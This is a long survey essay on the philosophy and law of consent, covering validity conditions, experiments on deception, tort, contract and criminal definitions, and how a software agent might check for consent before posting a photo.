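
### The conditions of validity

Dougherty explains why some agreements fail by starting with a case that doesn't involve consent. In the example, adapted from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and the waste injures a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site. The officials can't defend themselves just by pointing out that the pedestrian chose to go that way. It also matters whether they had a good reason to dig, took reasonable care and warned people.

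Dougherty infers a general principle. If you have a duty to help someone make a decision, and she chooses as she does because you breached that duty, you can't appeal to her choice to justify interfering with her or her property. People who seek consent have several such duties. They must not threaten the consent-giver or impair her judgment, and they must tell her what she needs to know. (Singh lists similar conditions for software, along with legal ones such as a minimum age.)

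The condition of freedom rules out coerced consent. In one of Dougherty's cases, an officer threatens an unjustly arrested protester with prison unless he takes part in a research study. His agreement is plainly invalid. It is harder to say whether Alice, who drives Ben to work every day as a favour, coerces him if she threatens to stop unless he lets her post the picture. On a popular approach, a proposal is coercive if refusing it leaves a person below some baseline. If the baseline is what Ben is used to, Alice coerces him. The philosopher Robert Nozick instead sets the baseline at what a person would have if everyone did their duty, and by that standard she does not, because she never owed Ben the lifts. Nozick's baseline explains why a shop may refuse to hand over goods until you pay. It is too lenient a standard for judging Alice, though she may be mean without being coercive.

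Dougherty's principle doesn't cover threats from third parties. If Ben's brother bullies him into saying yes and Alice has no idea, she hasn't breached any duty to help Ben decide. Yet it is hard to believe that the brother can remove Ben's claim by frightening him. So the freedom condition must depend partly on Ben's situation, not only on how Alice behaved.

The same question arises about information. Dougherty describes a physician who fails to tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient signs the form but is unwilling to become sterile, so his consent is invalid. If he hadn't cared about sterility, the physician's silence would not have led him to sign. The physician would still have been negligent, because sterility might have mattered to the patient, but that is a different wrong from treating him against his will.

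A patient may also misunderstand what a doctor has carefully explained. Millum and Bromwich imagine Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of a vaccine. His doctor explains the risks and answers his questions. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him, and he says he is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. Millum and Bromwich argue that to give valid consent, he needs to understand only that he is consenting, how to consent or refuse, and what he is consenting to. He seems to understand all three. Dougherty thinks consent can also fail because the person giving it was in a poor position to decide, even if the other person did everything she could to help. On that view, it matters whether Miguel would have joined the trial if he had grasped the risks. If he would have refused, Dougherty's verdict seems better, although it means a conscientious doctor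 can wrong a patient without being to blame.

Ignorance does not always invalidate consent, because people can choose not to know. Dougherty points out that it seems possible to consent to a surprise. If Ben tells Alice to post whichever picture she likes, he can hardly complain that he didn't know which one she would pick.

For competence, Dougherty describes a physician who gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes the patient think less clearly and worry less about risks. Because of the sedative, the patient agrees to an operation. The physician can't rely on that agreement because the physician caused the impairment. But suppose Ben gets drunk at the party without Alice's help and shouts that she can post everything. Again she has breached no duty, and whether he is competent seems to depend on what he is agreeing to. He may be sober enough to permit a picture of himself dancing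 but too drunk to permit one of himself being sick.

The honesty condition concerns lies by the person seeking consent. Sommers contrasts two New York cases with opposite results. In 1888, a court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had persuaded a young woman to board a ship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, but meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later, a young man boarded a ship to Mexico after being promised railway work at thirty-five American dollars a month, but the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime." The railway job existed, but few people would cross a border for that wage. If a lie about something decisive always invalidates consent, neither traveller consented to the voyage.

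Even valid consent has a limited scope. For example, police who get permission to look for particular items may not search for anything they like. Millum and Bromwich discuss a harder case, in which a doctor asks Vincent if she can take a muscle sample from his arm with a needle. The consent form describes the needle accurately, and she offers to show it to him, but he is squeamish and doesn't look. He agrees, imagining the kind of needle used for blood tests. The real one is much wider, and he would have refused if he had known.

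For Millum and Bromwich, what Vincent consented to depends on what he and the doctor succeeded in communicating, given the setting. The two needn't have had the same needle in mind. If a friend texts that she is waiting outside in her car, you understand her even if you imagine a red car and it turns out to be white. But Vincent hasn't agreed to everything the word "needle" covers, since nobody would think he had permitted a gramophone needle. In a conversation about a muscle biopsy, "a needle" could mean any suitable medical needle or only the familiar kind. The form and the offer to show him the needle favour the broader reading. By the same test, if Ben knows that Alice shares her pictures only with friends, his yes doesn't let her sell this one to a newspaper, even if newspapers never crossed his mind.

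### What most people think about lies

Philosophers mostly agree that consent is invalid if it depends on a deliberate lie about something the consent-giver has said is decisive. Sommers tested whether the public agrees. She gave American adults short stories online in which one person will agree to something only on one condition, and another person, who knows this, lies that it is met and gets a yes. Participants rated how far the first person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The table gives the results for four of the stories that don't involve sex.

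| Subject of the lie | Participants | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether insurance covers an ankle operation | 97 | 66.6 |
| Whether a house for sale has termites | 48 | 73.3 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 72.6 |
| What the police are searching for | 58 | 82.5 |

Participants' opinions of each story varied widely. For the ankle operation, 66% of participants gave a rating above 50, and 35% gave the maximum. Sommers found a similar overall pattern in a nationally representative sample, using these four stories and a fifth about a man who lies about being married to get a woman to sleep with him.

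To test whether participants would call any yes consent, Sommers ran another experiment comparing lies with threats. The mean consent rating was 76 when a man obtained sex by lying about being married and 31 when he did so by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. A separate group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. So the participants did not count every yes as consent, and they were not simply expressing disapproval of the man.

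A further experiment compared agreement obtained by a lie with a refusal. A patient about to have ankle surgery is willing to have a bunion fixed at the same time, but only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon truthfully says it doesn't, and she refuses. In the other, he lies and says it does, and she agrees. He operates on the bunion in both. The 101 participants gave mean consent ratings of 8 for the refusal and 42 for the agreement. They also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes than the one who ignored her refusal (5.0 compared with 6.2 on a seven-point scale).

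Sommers concludes that people treat a yes obtained by deception as morally significant consent. The yes clearly made a difference to them, but 42 is below the middle of the scale. When asked to vote as jurors, 60% said that the surgeon who lied had committed battery, which the experiment defined as intentionally touching someone without their authorisation, and 69% said the same of the surgeon who ignored a refusal. The difference was not statistically significant. At least in this story, the yes obtained by deception seems to have made the wrong less serious without removing it, whereas valid consent would have removed it.

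Participants thought some lies undermined consent more than others. In one story from the last experiment, which had 604 participants, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. The professor lies either about which part of his body the exam will involve or about whether the students will learn anything new. Participants thought the students' learning mattered more to Brett, but that the lie about his body undermined his consent more. Responses to stories about a tattoo and a purchase followed the same pattern. This pattern resembles an old legal distinction between fraud about the act itself and fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it, and may help explain why the railway worker's case seemed less serious to the court.

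These results don't settle when consent is valid, as Sommers herself says. Majorities can be wrong about morality, and this one gave little weight to what Brett cared about, although consent is supposed to let people decide for themselves what matters. The results do undermine some philosophers' claim that everyone agrees fraud invalidates consent. They also suggest that people may not complain when someone has deceived them. One participant wrote that a doctor had once lied to him about his insurance cover, and that he had still consented "of my own free will". If Alice lies to Ben and he blames only himself, his silence is poor evidence that his consent was valid.

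### Where a yes counts for less than it seems

John Locke argued that people come under a government's authority only by consenting to it, but he also held that they consent tacitly just by living in its territory. In the 1960s, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that this makes consent empty because, in Singh's summary, the government rules people who never consented in just the same way as people who did. Pitkin thought that a government's legitimacy depends on its moral character, and she emphasised the duty to resist tyranny. Her criticism of Locke seems right, because the silent board members could easily have objected, while the only way to withdraw from a government by Locke's test is to emigrate.

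The best reply is to look for consent that people can really withhold. An immigrant who takes an oath of citizenship, for example, has expressly agreed to something. Political scientists also write about "losers' consent", the willingness of those who lose an election to accept that the winners may govern. Levinson and Pozen describe how populism and party polarisation have weakened it in the United States. Democracy becomes unstable without losers' consent, but a government's need for acceptance doesn't show that each person has permitted it to rule.

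Online privacy terms follow an approach called notice and choice, in which a company tells people what it will do with their information and asks for their consent. Singh traces this approach to the privacy scholar Alan Westin in 1967. Few people read the notice. Levinson and Pozen cite an experiment in which 98% of people registering for a fake social network failed to notice that they were giving up their firstborn child as payment. Singh adds that people can't negotiate the terms or foresee how companies will combine their information or pass it on. Such agreement often fails the information condition described above, and it is doubtful that it meets the freedom condition when people can hardly do without the service.

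Defenders of these terms argue that competition restrains companies, and that people who give away their data for a free service may simply not value privacy much. Stricter rules could take that bargain away from people who like it. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn offered a better defence in 1960. He wrote that customers don't agree to the individual clauses of a standard form, but give "blanket assent" to any terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. This describes what people do more accurately, and it excludes the clause about the firstborn child. But the customer then relies mostly on someone else's judgment of what is reasonable. The defence also doesn't apply to Ben and Carla, who never accepted the photo app's terms.

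Levinson and Pozen raise a more general doubt about consent between people with unequal power. The law mostly treats consent as either valid or invalid, but pressure and ignorance come in degrees, and so does the moral weight of consent. They cite Robert Hale and Morris Cohen, American legal scholars of the early twentieth century, who argued that workers accept bad terms because they need wages, and that the law helps create that need by deciding who owns what. Levinson and Pozen think better consent rules can't solve such problems by themselves. Where consent is only a means to something else, such as privacy, they would rely on it less whenever other regulation can achieve the same end at a reasonable cost. They also describe a "crisis of consent", meaning a loss of public faith in it, though they know of no polling that measures this.

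In reply, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that hard circumstances and inequality do not in themselves invalidate consent. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative and knows far less than the surgeon, yet his consent surely makes the operation permissible. If it didn't, the people with the fewest options would also lose the power to accept help. Levinson and Pozen accept that even very imperfect consent can reflect people's interests and leave them some autonomy. This is compatible with the waiver account, since a worker's consent can remove a claim even if the terms are unfair and her employer is exploiting her.

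Inequality matters more when the powerful person is the one asking. Suppose Alice is Carla's manager and wants to put the party picture on the company's website. She makes no threat and would never hold a refusal against Carla, but Carla can't be sure of that, and says yes to be safe. On Dougherty's principle, whether that yes is valid depends on what Alice owed Carla before asking. If Alice had a duty to make clear that Carla could refuse without penalty, and Carla agreed only because Alice didn't do so, Alice can't rely on the answer.

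## How courts judge consent after the event

If Carla sues over the picture on the company's website, a court will decide whether her yes was valid. The judge and jury will know far more than Alice did when she asked. The act is complete, so they can see what Alice posted and find out who saw it. Carla can testify about why she agreed, and Alice's lawyer can question her. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses.

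A court can also match the remedy to the wrong, the harm or the blame. Battery, assault and false imprisonment are intentional torts, civil wrongs for which the victim can sue. According to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, an overview on the American Law Institute's blog, people who sue for them can often win at least nominal damages without proving physical or emotional harm. A patient who was given an injection she had refused could therefore win a token sum even if the injection helped her. If someone is to blame but has wronged nobody, a prosecutor may still be able to charge them with an attempted crime.

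Consent can also affect damages when it does not fully clear the defendant of liability. Geisinger (2021), in *Does Saying "Yes" Always Make It Right?*, cites a North Dakota case about a guard's sexual conduct with a prisoner. The court held that consent was not a complete defence, but that the jury could consider it when allocating fault and setting damages.

### Who has to prove it

Suppose a patient says he refused an injection, the nurse says he agreed, and there is no other evidence. In most of the American states that have decided the question, the patient must prove that he did not consent. Canadian courts require the nurse to prove that he did. In torts against property, however, American courts generally treat consent as a defence, so someone who takes a mug must prove that the owner lent it.

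Geisinger reviewed the cases that place the burden on the plaintiff and found no court that had considered this contrast. Many courts had simply taken the rule from the earlier *Restatements* or a leading textbook. The drafters of the *Restatement Third*, the new edition, took no position and left the question to the courts.

Geisinger argues that the defendant should bear the burden of proving consent, because otherwise the law treats touching someone as acceptable unless that person can prove they didn't agree. This is a good argument, though the burden makes a difference only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden also affects how much it matters whether consent is a state of mind. A patient who has to prove he was unwilling can testify about his own mind, but a nurse who has to prove he was willing will usually need evidence of something he said, signed or did. So a court that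 puts the burden on defendants gives them a reason to make sure the other person expresses consent, even if the court defines consent as purely mental.

### Willingness the actor knows nothing about

Simons, the chief drafter of the *Restatement Third*'s rules on consent, calls a person's willingness for the conduct to occur *actual consent*. Section 892 of the *Restatement Second* defines consent as "willingness in fact for conduct to occur" and adds that the person need not communicate it to the actor. A patient can express this willingness by signing a form, or a court can infer it from behaviour. For example, someone who visits her doctor for an annual check-up is almost certainly willing for the doctor to touch her in the usual ways.

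In most tort cases, it doesn't matter whether consent must be communicated. Courts are seldom convinced that someone was willing if she told nobody, and a separate rule protects people who reasonably mistake an unwilling person for a willing one. The question matters only when the person was willing but the actor had no good reason to think so.

Simons gives the example of Harry, an escape artist who announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach as hard as they can at a certain time and place. Penn, an envious magician who hasn't heard the announcement, happens to come along at that time and punches Harry, who has braced himself for a blow. On Simons's account, Penn is not liable for battery because Harry was willing, but Penn is still culpable and might be guilty of a criminal attempt.

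Penn pays nothing because tort damages compensate a victim for a wrong, and Harry got what he had invited. If Penn deserves punishment for his malice, that is a matter for the criminal courts. Like the owner of the swimming pool, Harry had told people what he was willing to allow, so the case doesn't show that consent can exist without being expressed to anyone. Section 892 also says only that willingness need not be communicated to *the actor*.

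The *Restatement*'s tonsils example goes further, and Simons finds it troubling because doctors would have less incentive to get proper consent if a patient's unspoken wishes could protect them from liability. This worry is about what other doctors will do in future, not whether this surgeon wronged this patient. But a court deciding a past case also has to consider how its rule will affect later ones.

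Courts must also avoid judging consent by how things turned out. Geisinger cites a Washington State case in which the plaintiff had agreed to horseplay and suffered a broken neck. He could not recover damages because he had accepted the risks of the game. Simons thinks it is usually more accurate to say that such a person consents to the conduct and to a risk of harm, not to the harm itself.

The American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) announced in April 2026 that the official text of the *Restatement Third*, including a chapter on consent, was in print. The institute's members had approved a draft of the sections on actual and apparent consent in 2019. The draft's contents, which appear in the institute's *Torts*, include a comment that keeps the older rule that actual consent "does not require communication of willingness to the actor".

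### The passenger who held out her arm

*Apparent consent* exists when the actor reasonably believes that the person actually consents, even if the belief is mistaken. The best-known case is *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.*, in which Mary O'Brien was vaccinated on board ship. In Hurd's version, she didn't realise that an injection was coming, but according to Knowlton's opinion, she testified that she understood the women were to be vaccinated.

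About 200 women had gathered below deck on the way to Boston. Passengers without a certificate of vaccination faced quarantine or vaccination by another doctor when they arrived. O'Brien stood about fifteen feet away and watched the surgeon examine the women's arms and vaccinate those who had no mark. When her turn came, he told her that she had no mark and should be vaccinated. She replied that an earlier vaccination had left no mark. He said he would vaccinate her again, and she held up her arm. She never told him she didn't want the vaccination, and she later used his certificate to get through quarantine.

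O'Brien lost, and Knowlton did not have to decide whether she was willing. He wrote that if her behaviour indicated consent, the surgeon was justified whatever she privately felt, because the surgeon could judge only by her "overt acts" and the feelings she showed. Her remark about the earlier vaccination might have been an objection, and the prospect of quarantine put some pressure on her. But Knowlton found nothing in her conduct from which the surgeon could have known that she didn't want the certificate, or didn't want to be vaccinated if that was necessary to get it.

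Simons removes this uncertainty in his version, where the passenger tells a friend that she is unwilling and then holds out her arm to the ship's nurse. She doesn't consent, but the nurse reasonably thinks she does and so is not liable.

Simons separates actual from apparent consent by imagining that we give the plaintiff a reliable truth serum after the event and ask whether he was willing at the time. If he says yes, he actually consented. If he says no, but a reasonable person in the actor's position would have believed he consented, his consent was only apparent. He loses his lawsuit in both cases, but in the second he was still wronged.

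Suppose we give the serum to Ben after his younger brother has answered Alice's message on his phone. Ben truthfully says that he wasn't willing, so Alice needs apparent consent. Some American courts would refuse to find it, because they require the actor's belief to rest on the plaintiff's own words or conduct. Most courts that have considered the question also accept other grounds, such as another person's words or a common custom, and Simons agrees with them. (The *Restatement Third* covers injuries to persons, but The ALI Adviser notes that its principles of consent should also be useful, with some changes, in cases of trespass and invasion of privacy.)

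The test works only if we ask whether Ben was willing when Alice posted the picture. Learning that he would not have minded would show at most presumed consent, a separate category for people who had no real chance to answer. Courts have no serum, so they must rely on what people said and did at the time, and on testimony that regret or the hope of damages may have influenced.

### Why a reasonable mistake protects the actor

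Simons accepts that apparent consent does not remove the wrong, and compares it with mistaken self-defence. A man who reasonably but mistakenly thinks that someone is threatening him with a knife may use proportionate force. He has acted reasonably, but he has hurt someone who did nothing to deserve it.

Simons gives several reasons for protecting the actor. It is fair to let people rely on reasonable appearances. If doctors and athletes had to pay whenever a court later found that someone hadn't consented, they might spend too much time checking or give up altogether. People with unusual objections can often speak up, and once someone has said he doesn't want to shake hands, nobody can claim to have thought he did. Battery also requires only an intention to touch, so without this protection an innocent mistake about consent could turn an ordinary touch into a battery.

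These reasons explain why a careful actor should not have to pay, but they don't explain as clearly why the other person should bear the loss. On Bolinger's view, an innocent mistake doesn't reduce the compensation due, whereas apparent consent rules it out. Courts do sometimes make blameless people pay, as when the shipowner had to compensate the owner of the damaged dock. O'Brien's case differs partly because she held out her arm and so helped to cause any mistake the surgeon made. Ben did nothing to mislead Alice, so the courts that require the plaintiff's own words or conduct treat people like him more fairly, while the majority's rule makes it easier for people to deal with one another.

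Apparent consent requires a reasonable belief that the other person consents, not just an honest one. Simons describes a man who keeps kissing his date despite her clear protests because he honestly thinks they are insincere. He is liable because no reasonable person would have thought that. Simons infers that actors have a duty to take reasonable steps to find out whether the other person consents, though they need not rule out every mistake. The nurse in his version of the vaccination case didn't have to ask the passenger's friends what she had told them, but a nurse who heard her say no could not rely on her outstretched arm.

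### Consent in name only

Courts have also used "implied consent" for almost anything short of an explicit yes. The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, which reproduces part of the 2019 draft, advises against the phrase because it can mean either real consent that a court infers from behaviour or a conclusion that the defendant should win even though the plaintiff objected.

Simons's position has changed. An earlier draft that he quotes had a category of "implied-in-law" consent for cases such as pushing past a passenger on a crowded bus. This category could protect the person pushing even if the passenger had objected. The 2019 draft dropped it and instead treated minor, clearly justifiable contacts as a reason for denying liability that didn't depend on consent. In the abstract of an article posted by LexBlog (2026), Simons argues for abandoning the category entirely. This seems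 right, because someone who says "don't touch me" has not consented, however good the reason for squeezing past her.

### Agreements that bind

Simons thinks that a communicative account may well make sense in contract law, because it is valuable for courts to enforce the terms people publicly accepted. If Alice offers Carla a print for ten pounds and Carla accepts, Carla is normally entitled to it at that price, even if Alice could prove with the truth serum that she was thinking of a hundred. Carla may already have acted on the agreement by buying a frame.

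Outward agreement also has a greater legal effect in contract law than apparent consent has in tort. Westen notes that consent to a contract takes the form of a promise, so it gives the other person a right and does not just remove a duty. The message from Ben's phone may protect Alice from having to pay for what she has already done, but it doesn't entitle her to leave the picture up once Ben objects. Carla can enforce her agreement with Alice, so she has a stronger need to know its terms from what Alice says.

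### Mistaken belief in criminal law

Criminal codes differ on what consent is. According to Westen, Canada's code defines consent to sex as a person's subjective choice, while Minnesota's requires "words or overt actions" indicating agreement. Most codes do not specify whether consent is the choice or its expression.

Westen tests the two definitions on cases of coerced sex, but borrowing a car makes the same point. Suppose a man secretly threatens to beat his brother unless the brother lends his car to a neighbour. The brother hands over the keys with a smile, and the neighbour drives away suspecting nothing. The neighbour is innocent under either definition. If consent is an attitude, the brother didn't freely consent, but the neighbour lacked *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most crimes require. If consent is an expression, the brother did consent.

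Suppose a thief threatens a car's owner, who pretends to be terrified but is happy to let the car go because the police are filming. The thief is guilty only of an attempt if consent is an attitude, but of the full offence if it is an expression. The definition therefore affects how serious his crime is more than whether he is guilty.

Westen compares this choice with the difference between murder and larceny. Murder requires a death, but a thief can commit larceny even if he fails to deprive the owner of the property permanently. Andrew Ashworth, a scholar of criminal law, argues that offenders deserve punishment only for what they intended and were willing to do, not for whether they succeeded. The philosopher Antony Duff replies that the harm matters too, because it is right to feel relief when a crime harms nobody and grief when it harms someone. Westen agrees with Ashworth about what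 offenders deserve, but thinks a state may be more lenient when nobody suffered the harm. He therefore leaves the definition of consent to each legislature.

Defining consent as an attitude or as outward agreement can lead to different results, depending on how the law treats mistakes. If a code defines consent as an attitude and acquits anyone who honestly believed there was consent, however unreasonably, a man who thought his date's protests were insincere would go free. A code that required outward agreement could convict him, because he heard her refuse. Tort law avoids this problem by requiring a reasonable belief. Simons calls apparent consent "a mens rea doctrine in actus reus clothing", meaning a rule about the actor's state of mind presented as a rule about what happened.

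### Willingness or agreement

The American Law Institute's members had to choose between these definitions when they revised the sexual offences in the *Model Penal Code*, a set of recommended criminal laws for American states. Dougherty quotes an earlier draft that defined consent as "positive agreement, communicated by either words or actions". At the 2016 annual meeting, the Yale law professor Kate Stith proposed an amendment from the floor. The Institute reported that the amendment passed and that the members then approved the amended definition.

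The American Law Institute's *Updated "Consent" Definition* (2016) defines consent as willingness to engage in a specific sexual act. A court may infer consent from what a person did or didn't do, considering all the circumstances. People don't have to resist to show that they did not consent, but a court may consider a lack of resistance. Consent can be withdrawn at any time, and a clear verbal refusal establishes a lack of consent unless the person later consents.

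Under this definition, consent depends on what a person expresses as well as on whether they are privately willing. A person who is willing but says no has not consented, while a person who is willing and says nothing may have. So saying no rules out consent, but saying yes is only evidence of willingness. This difference makes sense because ignoring a sincere refusal is much worse than needlessly respecting an insincere one.

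The definition remained controversial. Writing for Pennsylvania's prosecutors in *Proposed Revisions to Model Penal Code*, Rowe called it "incredibly dangerous and short-sighted" to let inaction count towards consent. The definition treats inaction as evidence of willingness, not as a substitute for it, but a jury may not distinguish between the two. A person too frightened to move may look much the same as one who is willing and shy.

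The revised code, which the institute finalised in 2022, does require people to communicate in advance in one case, when someone relies on its new defence of permission to use force. Erin Murphy describes this defence in *Article 213 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code*. *Consenting to Change* (2023) explains that the permission must be explicit and verbal. A 2017 draft that Simons describes also required a word or gesture for withdrawing it. This resembles Dougherty's view that consent requires more communication when the stakes are higher.

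Some state legislators want more demanding definitions. The New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A01140* (2025), introduced in January, would define consent as a "freely given, knowledgeable and informed agreement". The Assembly's *An Act to amend the penal law, in relation to consent* (2025), introduced in February, would define consent to sexual contact as a "knowing, voluntary, and mutual decision" that people can give by words or actions. Neither has been enacted. Both build conditions of validity into the definition of consent, as the English statute of the 1970s did. The second also combines the two accounts, since a decision is mental but people give this one outwardly.

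### Different definitions for different purposes

| Branch of law | What consent is | Effect of a mistake | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | Willingness, even if the actor never hears of it | A reasonable belief in consent prevents liability | To compensate people for wrongs without penalising reasonable conduct |
| Contract | Outward agreement | A private reservation usually changes nothing | To let people rely on what others have agreed to |
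| Criminal law that defines consent as an attitude | A subjective choice | The actor may lack a guilty mind, or be guilty only of an attempt | To reflect the harm to the victim as well as the actor's blame |
| Criminal law that defines consent as an expression | Words or conduct indicating agreement | The actor is judged mainly by what the other person expressed | To punish people for what they could have known |

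Tort and criminal law can define consent differently, even for the same act. The ALI Adviser points out that criminal penalties can be much more severe than tort liability, so criminal law may have more reason to be cautious before treating an encounter as non-consensual. If criminal law does treat an encounter that way, tort law very probably should too.

The legal definitions therefore give only limited support to either side in the philosophical debate. Tort law supports the mental view of whether someone was wronged, but courts use outward signs to decide whether a mistake about consent was reasonable. Courts have good reason to look at a contract's outward terms, because people need to rely on agreements, but this matters less when someone is only giving a permission they can withdraw. Alice can't verify someone's state of mind before posting a picture, but she can ask what a reasonable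 person would believe on the evidence she has now, as a court would later ask when judging apparent consent.

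## Deciding before acting

A court deciding whether Alice had apparent consent considers the evidence she had when she posted the picture. Her software agent, deciding whether to post, can still improve that evidence by messaging Ben and waiting for his answer. Singh contrasts the court's retrospective view of consent with the agent's prospective view. He wants to assess an agent's decisions about when to give consent, when to obtain it, and when to act on the consent of others. In one evening, Alice's agent might have to decide whether to let Carla's agent post a picture of Alice, whether to ask Ben before posting a picture he appears in, and whether to rely on another friend's consent to something similar a month ago.

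Singh cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking responsibility. People have a forward-looking responsibility when it is up to them to make sure something happens. They have a backward-looking responsibility when they are accountable, and perhaps to blame, for something that has already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction, and gives a parent's responsibility to care for a child as an example of the forward-looking kind. People who neglect a forward-looking responsibility may have to answer for the result, though ignorance may excuse them from blame. But for someone still deciding whether to act, the prospect of an excuse is not a reason to go ahead.

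Singh's claim that the literature is retrospective is only partly fair. Four years earlier, Dougherty (2018) asked in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* what people must find out before they act. Bolinger likens a consenting person to a lawmaker who sets the rules for how others may treat her. She concludes that consent, like a good law, must be prospective, observable and fairly stable.

The claim is fairer if it is about practical guidance. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, complains that philosophers judge their examples like examiners who have "the answer key". They stipulate what each person intended and how much was at stake, while people in real situations have to work this out and may disagree. Alice's agent also has to work out whether Ben is willing, because nobody has stipulated that he is.

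### Consent that others can observe

To argue that consent has to be observable, Bolinger imagines a world without consent, where a serious intrusion is permissible only if the person stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that he doesn't strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth would like to help, but she cares more about not violating anyone's rights. Arnold may be insincere, or he may discover halfway through that he doesn't want the operation after all. In either case, Beth would have done him a serious wrong and might owe him compensation. She would wrong nobody by declining, so she may reasonably decline, and Arnold doesn't get his operation.

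If Arnold can consent, he can take over this risk, so Beth will not have wronged him even if he turns out to be mistaken about what he wanted. But this helps Beth only if she can tell that he has consented. If consent depends on a decision or intention in Arnold's mind, his signature is only evidence of it, and Beth still risks wronging him by operating. Bolinger calls this problem normative opacity. Careful people can avoid blame, but they can't be sure they won't wrong someone, and somebody has to bear the consequences when they guess wrong.

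Bolinger's solution is a convention that attaches permission to behaviour. A person consents if he satisfies the correct account of ordinary, sincere consent, whatever that is, or if he communicates that he does and doesn't cancel the message. The other person then has permission unless their own best evidence undermines it. For example, someone tells his flatmate to feel free to borrow the car over the weekend and says where the key is, without really thinking about it or meaning to consent. Bolinger thinks he can't complain if the flatmate then uses the car.

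People could easily abuse such a convention, so Bolinger limits what can count as a signal. Her *publicity* condition requires most people in the community to know that the behaviour signals consent, and to expect others to know it. Her *burdens* condition requires that people can generally avoid the behaviour without undue burden, measured over a whole life and not just on one occasion.

These conditions exclude some signals that would be very convenient for Alice's agent. Smiling at a camera may show that Ben is happy for someone to take his picture, but it is not common knowledge that a smile permits anyone to publish it, and never smiling in photographs would be a heavy burden to bear for privacy. A rule that treats an hour's silence as a yes also fails, because Ben would have to keep checking his phone for as long as he had friends with cameras. Writing "yes, post it" easily meets both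 conditions.

A signal of consent may be strong enough for one act but too weak for another. Bolinger holds that if a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the person giving consent, nobody may rely on a weak signal when a stronger one is easy to get. A thumbs-up from Ben might mean only that he has seen the message. That may be enough for a picture of the back of his head at a party, but for the picture of him in his hospital bed, the agent should ask what he meant.

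On Bolinger's account, the person who gave the signal sometimes bears the consequences of a mistake. Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand, not knowing that this places a bid. The auctioneer may record the bid unless he can see that she doesn't understand. In another case, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it. The doctor operates, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed. The doctor is blameless, but he has wronged the patient and owes her compensation. Unlike the patient, who did nothing, Adele did something that she could have avoided and that other people could reasonably expect her to understand.

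The mix-up also shows that even when consent is observable, it can be unclear who gave it. The doctor couldn't see who had signed the form, and Alice's agent can't see whether Ben or his younger brother typed the reply. This kind of doubt is easier to resolve than doubt about what Ben privately intended, because a phone call can establish who sent a message, but even repeated calls can't prove an intention.

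### The duty to find out

Dougherty gives similar advice without settling what consent is. He argues that anyone who needs another person's consent has a *duty of due diligence* towards that person. Alice can comply by not posting the picture, or by posting it only after adequately investigating whether Ben has decided that he is willing.

The duty rests on the more general idea that if we have a duty to respect someone's rights, we also have a duty to find out whether our action would respect those rights. Dougherty thinks we owe the investigation to the person concerned. By contrast, if we have a duty to preserve the Great Barrier Reef for its own sake, we should find out whether we are bleaching the coral, but we don't owe that to anyone in particular. If Alice posts without checking, she acts as though she were prepared to post against Ben's will, which disrespects him even if he turns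 out to be willing.

How much an agent must check for consent depends on the stakes and on how burdensome it would be to find out more. In Dougherty's example, Anya emails Brittney to ask if she can borrow her car for the rest of the day. Brittney thinks that this is fine, but a commotion in the office distracts her before she can reply, and Camila secretly answers yes from Brittney's account. Anya takes the car. Dougherty holds that Anya has done her duty, since email is convenient and fairly reliable, and visiting Brittney's office would be excessive for borrowing a car. If further checking were no burden, however, she would have had to do it.

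Anya's diligence doesn't settle whether she had consent. She did on the mental view, because Brittney had made up her mind, but not on the communicative view, because Brittney had expressed nothing. Defenders of either view can accept the duty, since it concerns the steps people take to comply with another duty. Dougherty adds that the duty weakens the argument that consent must be communicated so that people can know about it. If people investigate before they act, they will usually know anyway. Bolinger could reply that no investigation would guarantee that Beth avoids wronging Arnold.

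In his later book *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty gives evidence a bigger role. He argues that an act falls within the scope of someone's consent only if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as covering it, including evidence the other person has a duty to collect. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, finds the consequences strange. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor isn't sure he has understood. We would expect her to wonder whether he has consented, but on Dougherty's later principle she should be confident that he hasn't. If she then learns more about how he speaks, and it becomes clear that he meant to agree, the biopsy comes within his consent although he has done nothing new.

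Ichikawa treats the duty to check as separate from the question of consent. In his example, a friend asks to use your back yard to meet some people while you are away. You say "sure, that's fine", but a passing train drowns out the words and you rush off. Ichikawa thinks you have consented, and that if your friend has people over without checking what you said, he is too cavalier about your rights but doesn't violate them. This seems right, since it would be odd to respond to doubt by checking if there were nothing yet to find out. An agent that followed this view would record whether Ben had said yes separately from how well it had checked.

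### Why a late yes doesn't count

Renzo rules out giving consent after the act, so an agent couldn't post the picture first and get Ben's consent later. He also rules out revoking consent to past conduct. Either power would defeat the efforts of anyone trying to respect other people's decisions. If the father could revoke his permission once the money was gone, the estranged son would have achieved little by asking before he took it.

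This is a good argument against revoking consent retroactively, but a weaker one against giving consent retroactively. If Ben could make Alice's wrong permissible by approving of it a week later, nobody who tried to act properly would suffer. Renzo acknowledges that some philosophers think retroactive consent can serve valuable purposes. He says that if they are right, consent has different limits from the ones he describes, but his wider account survives.

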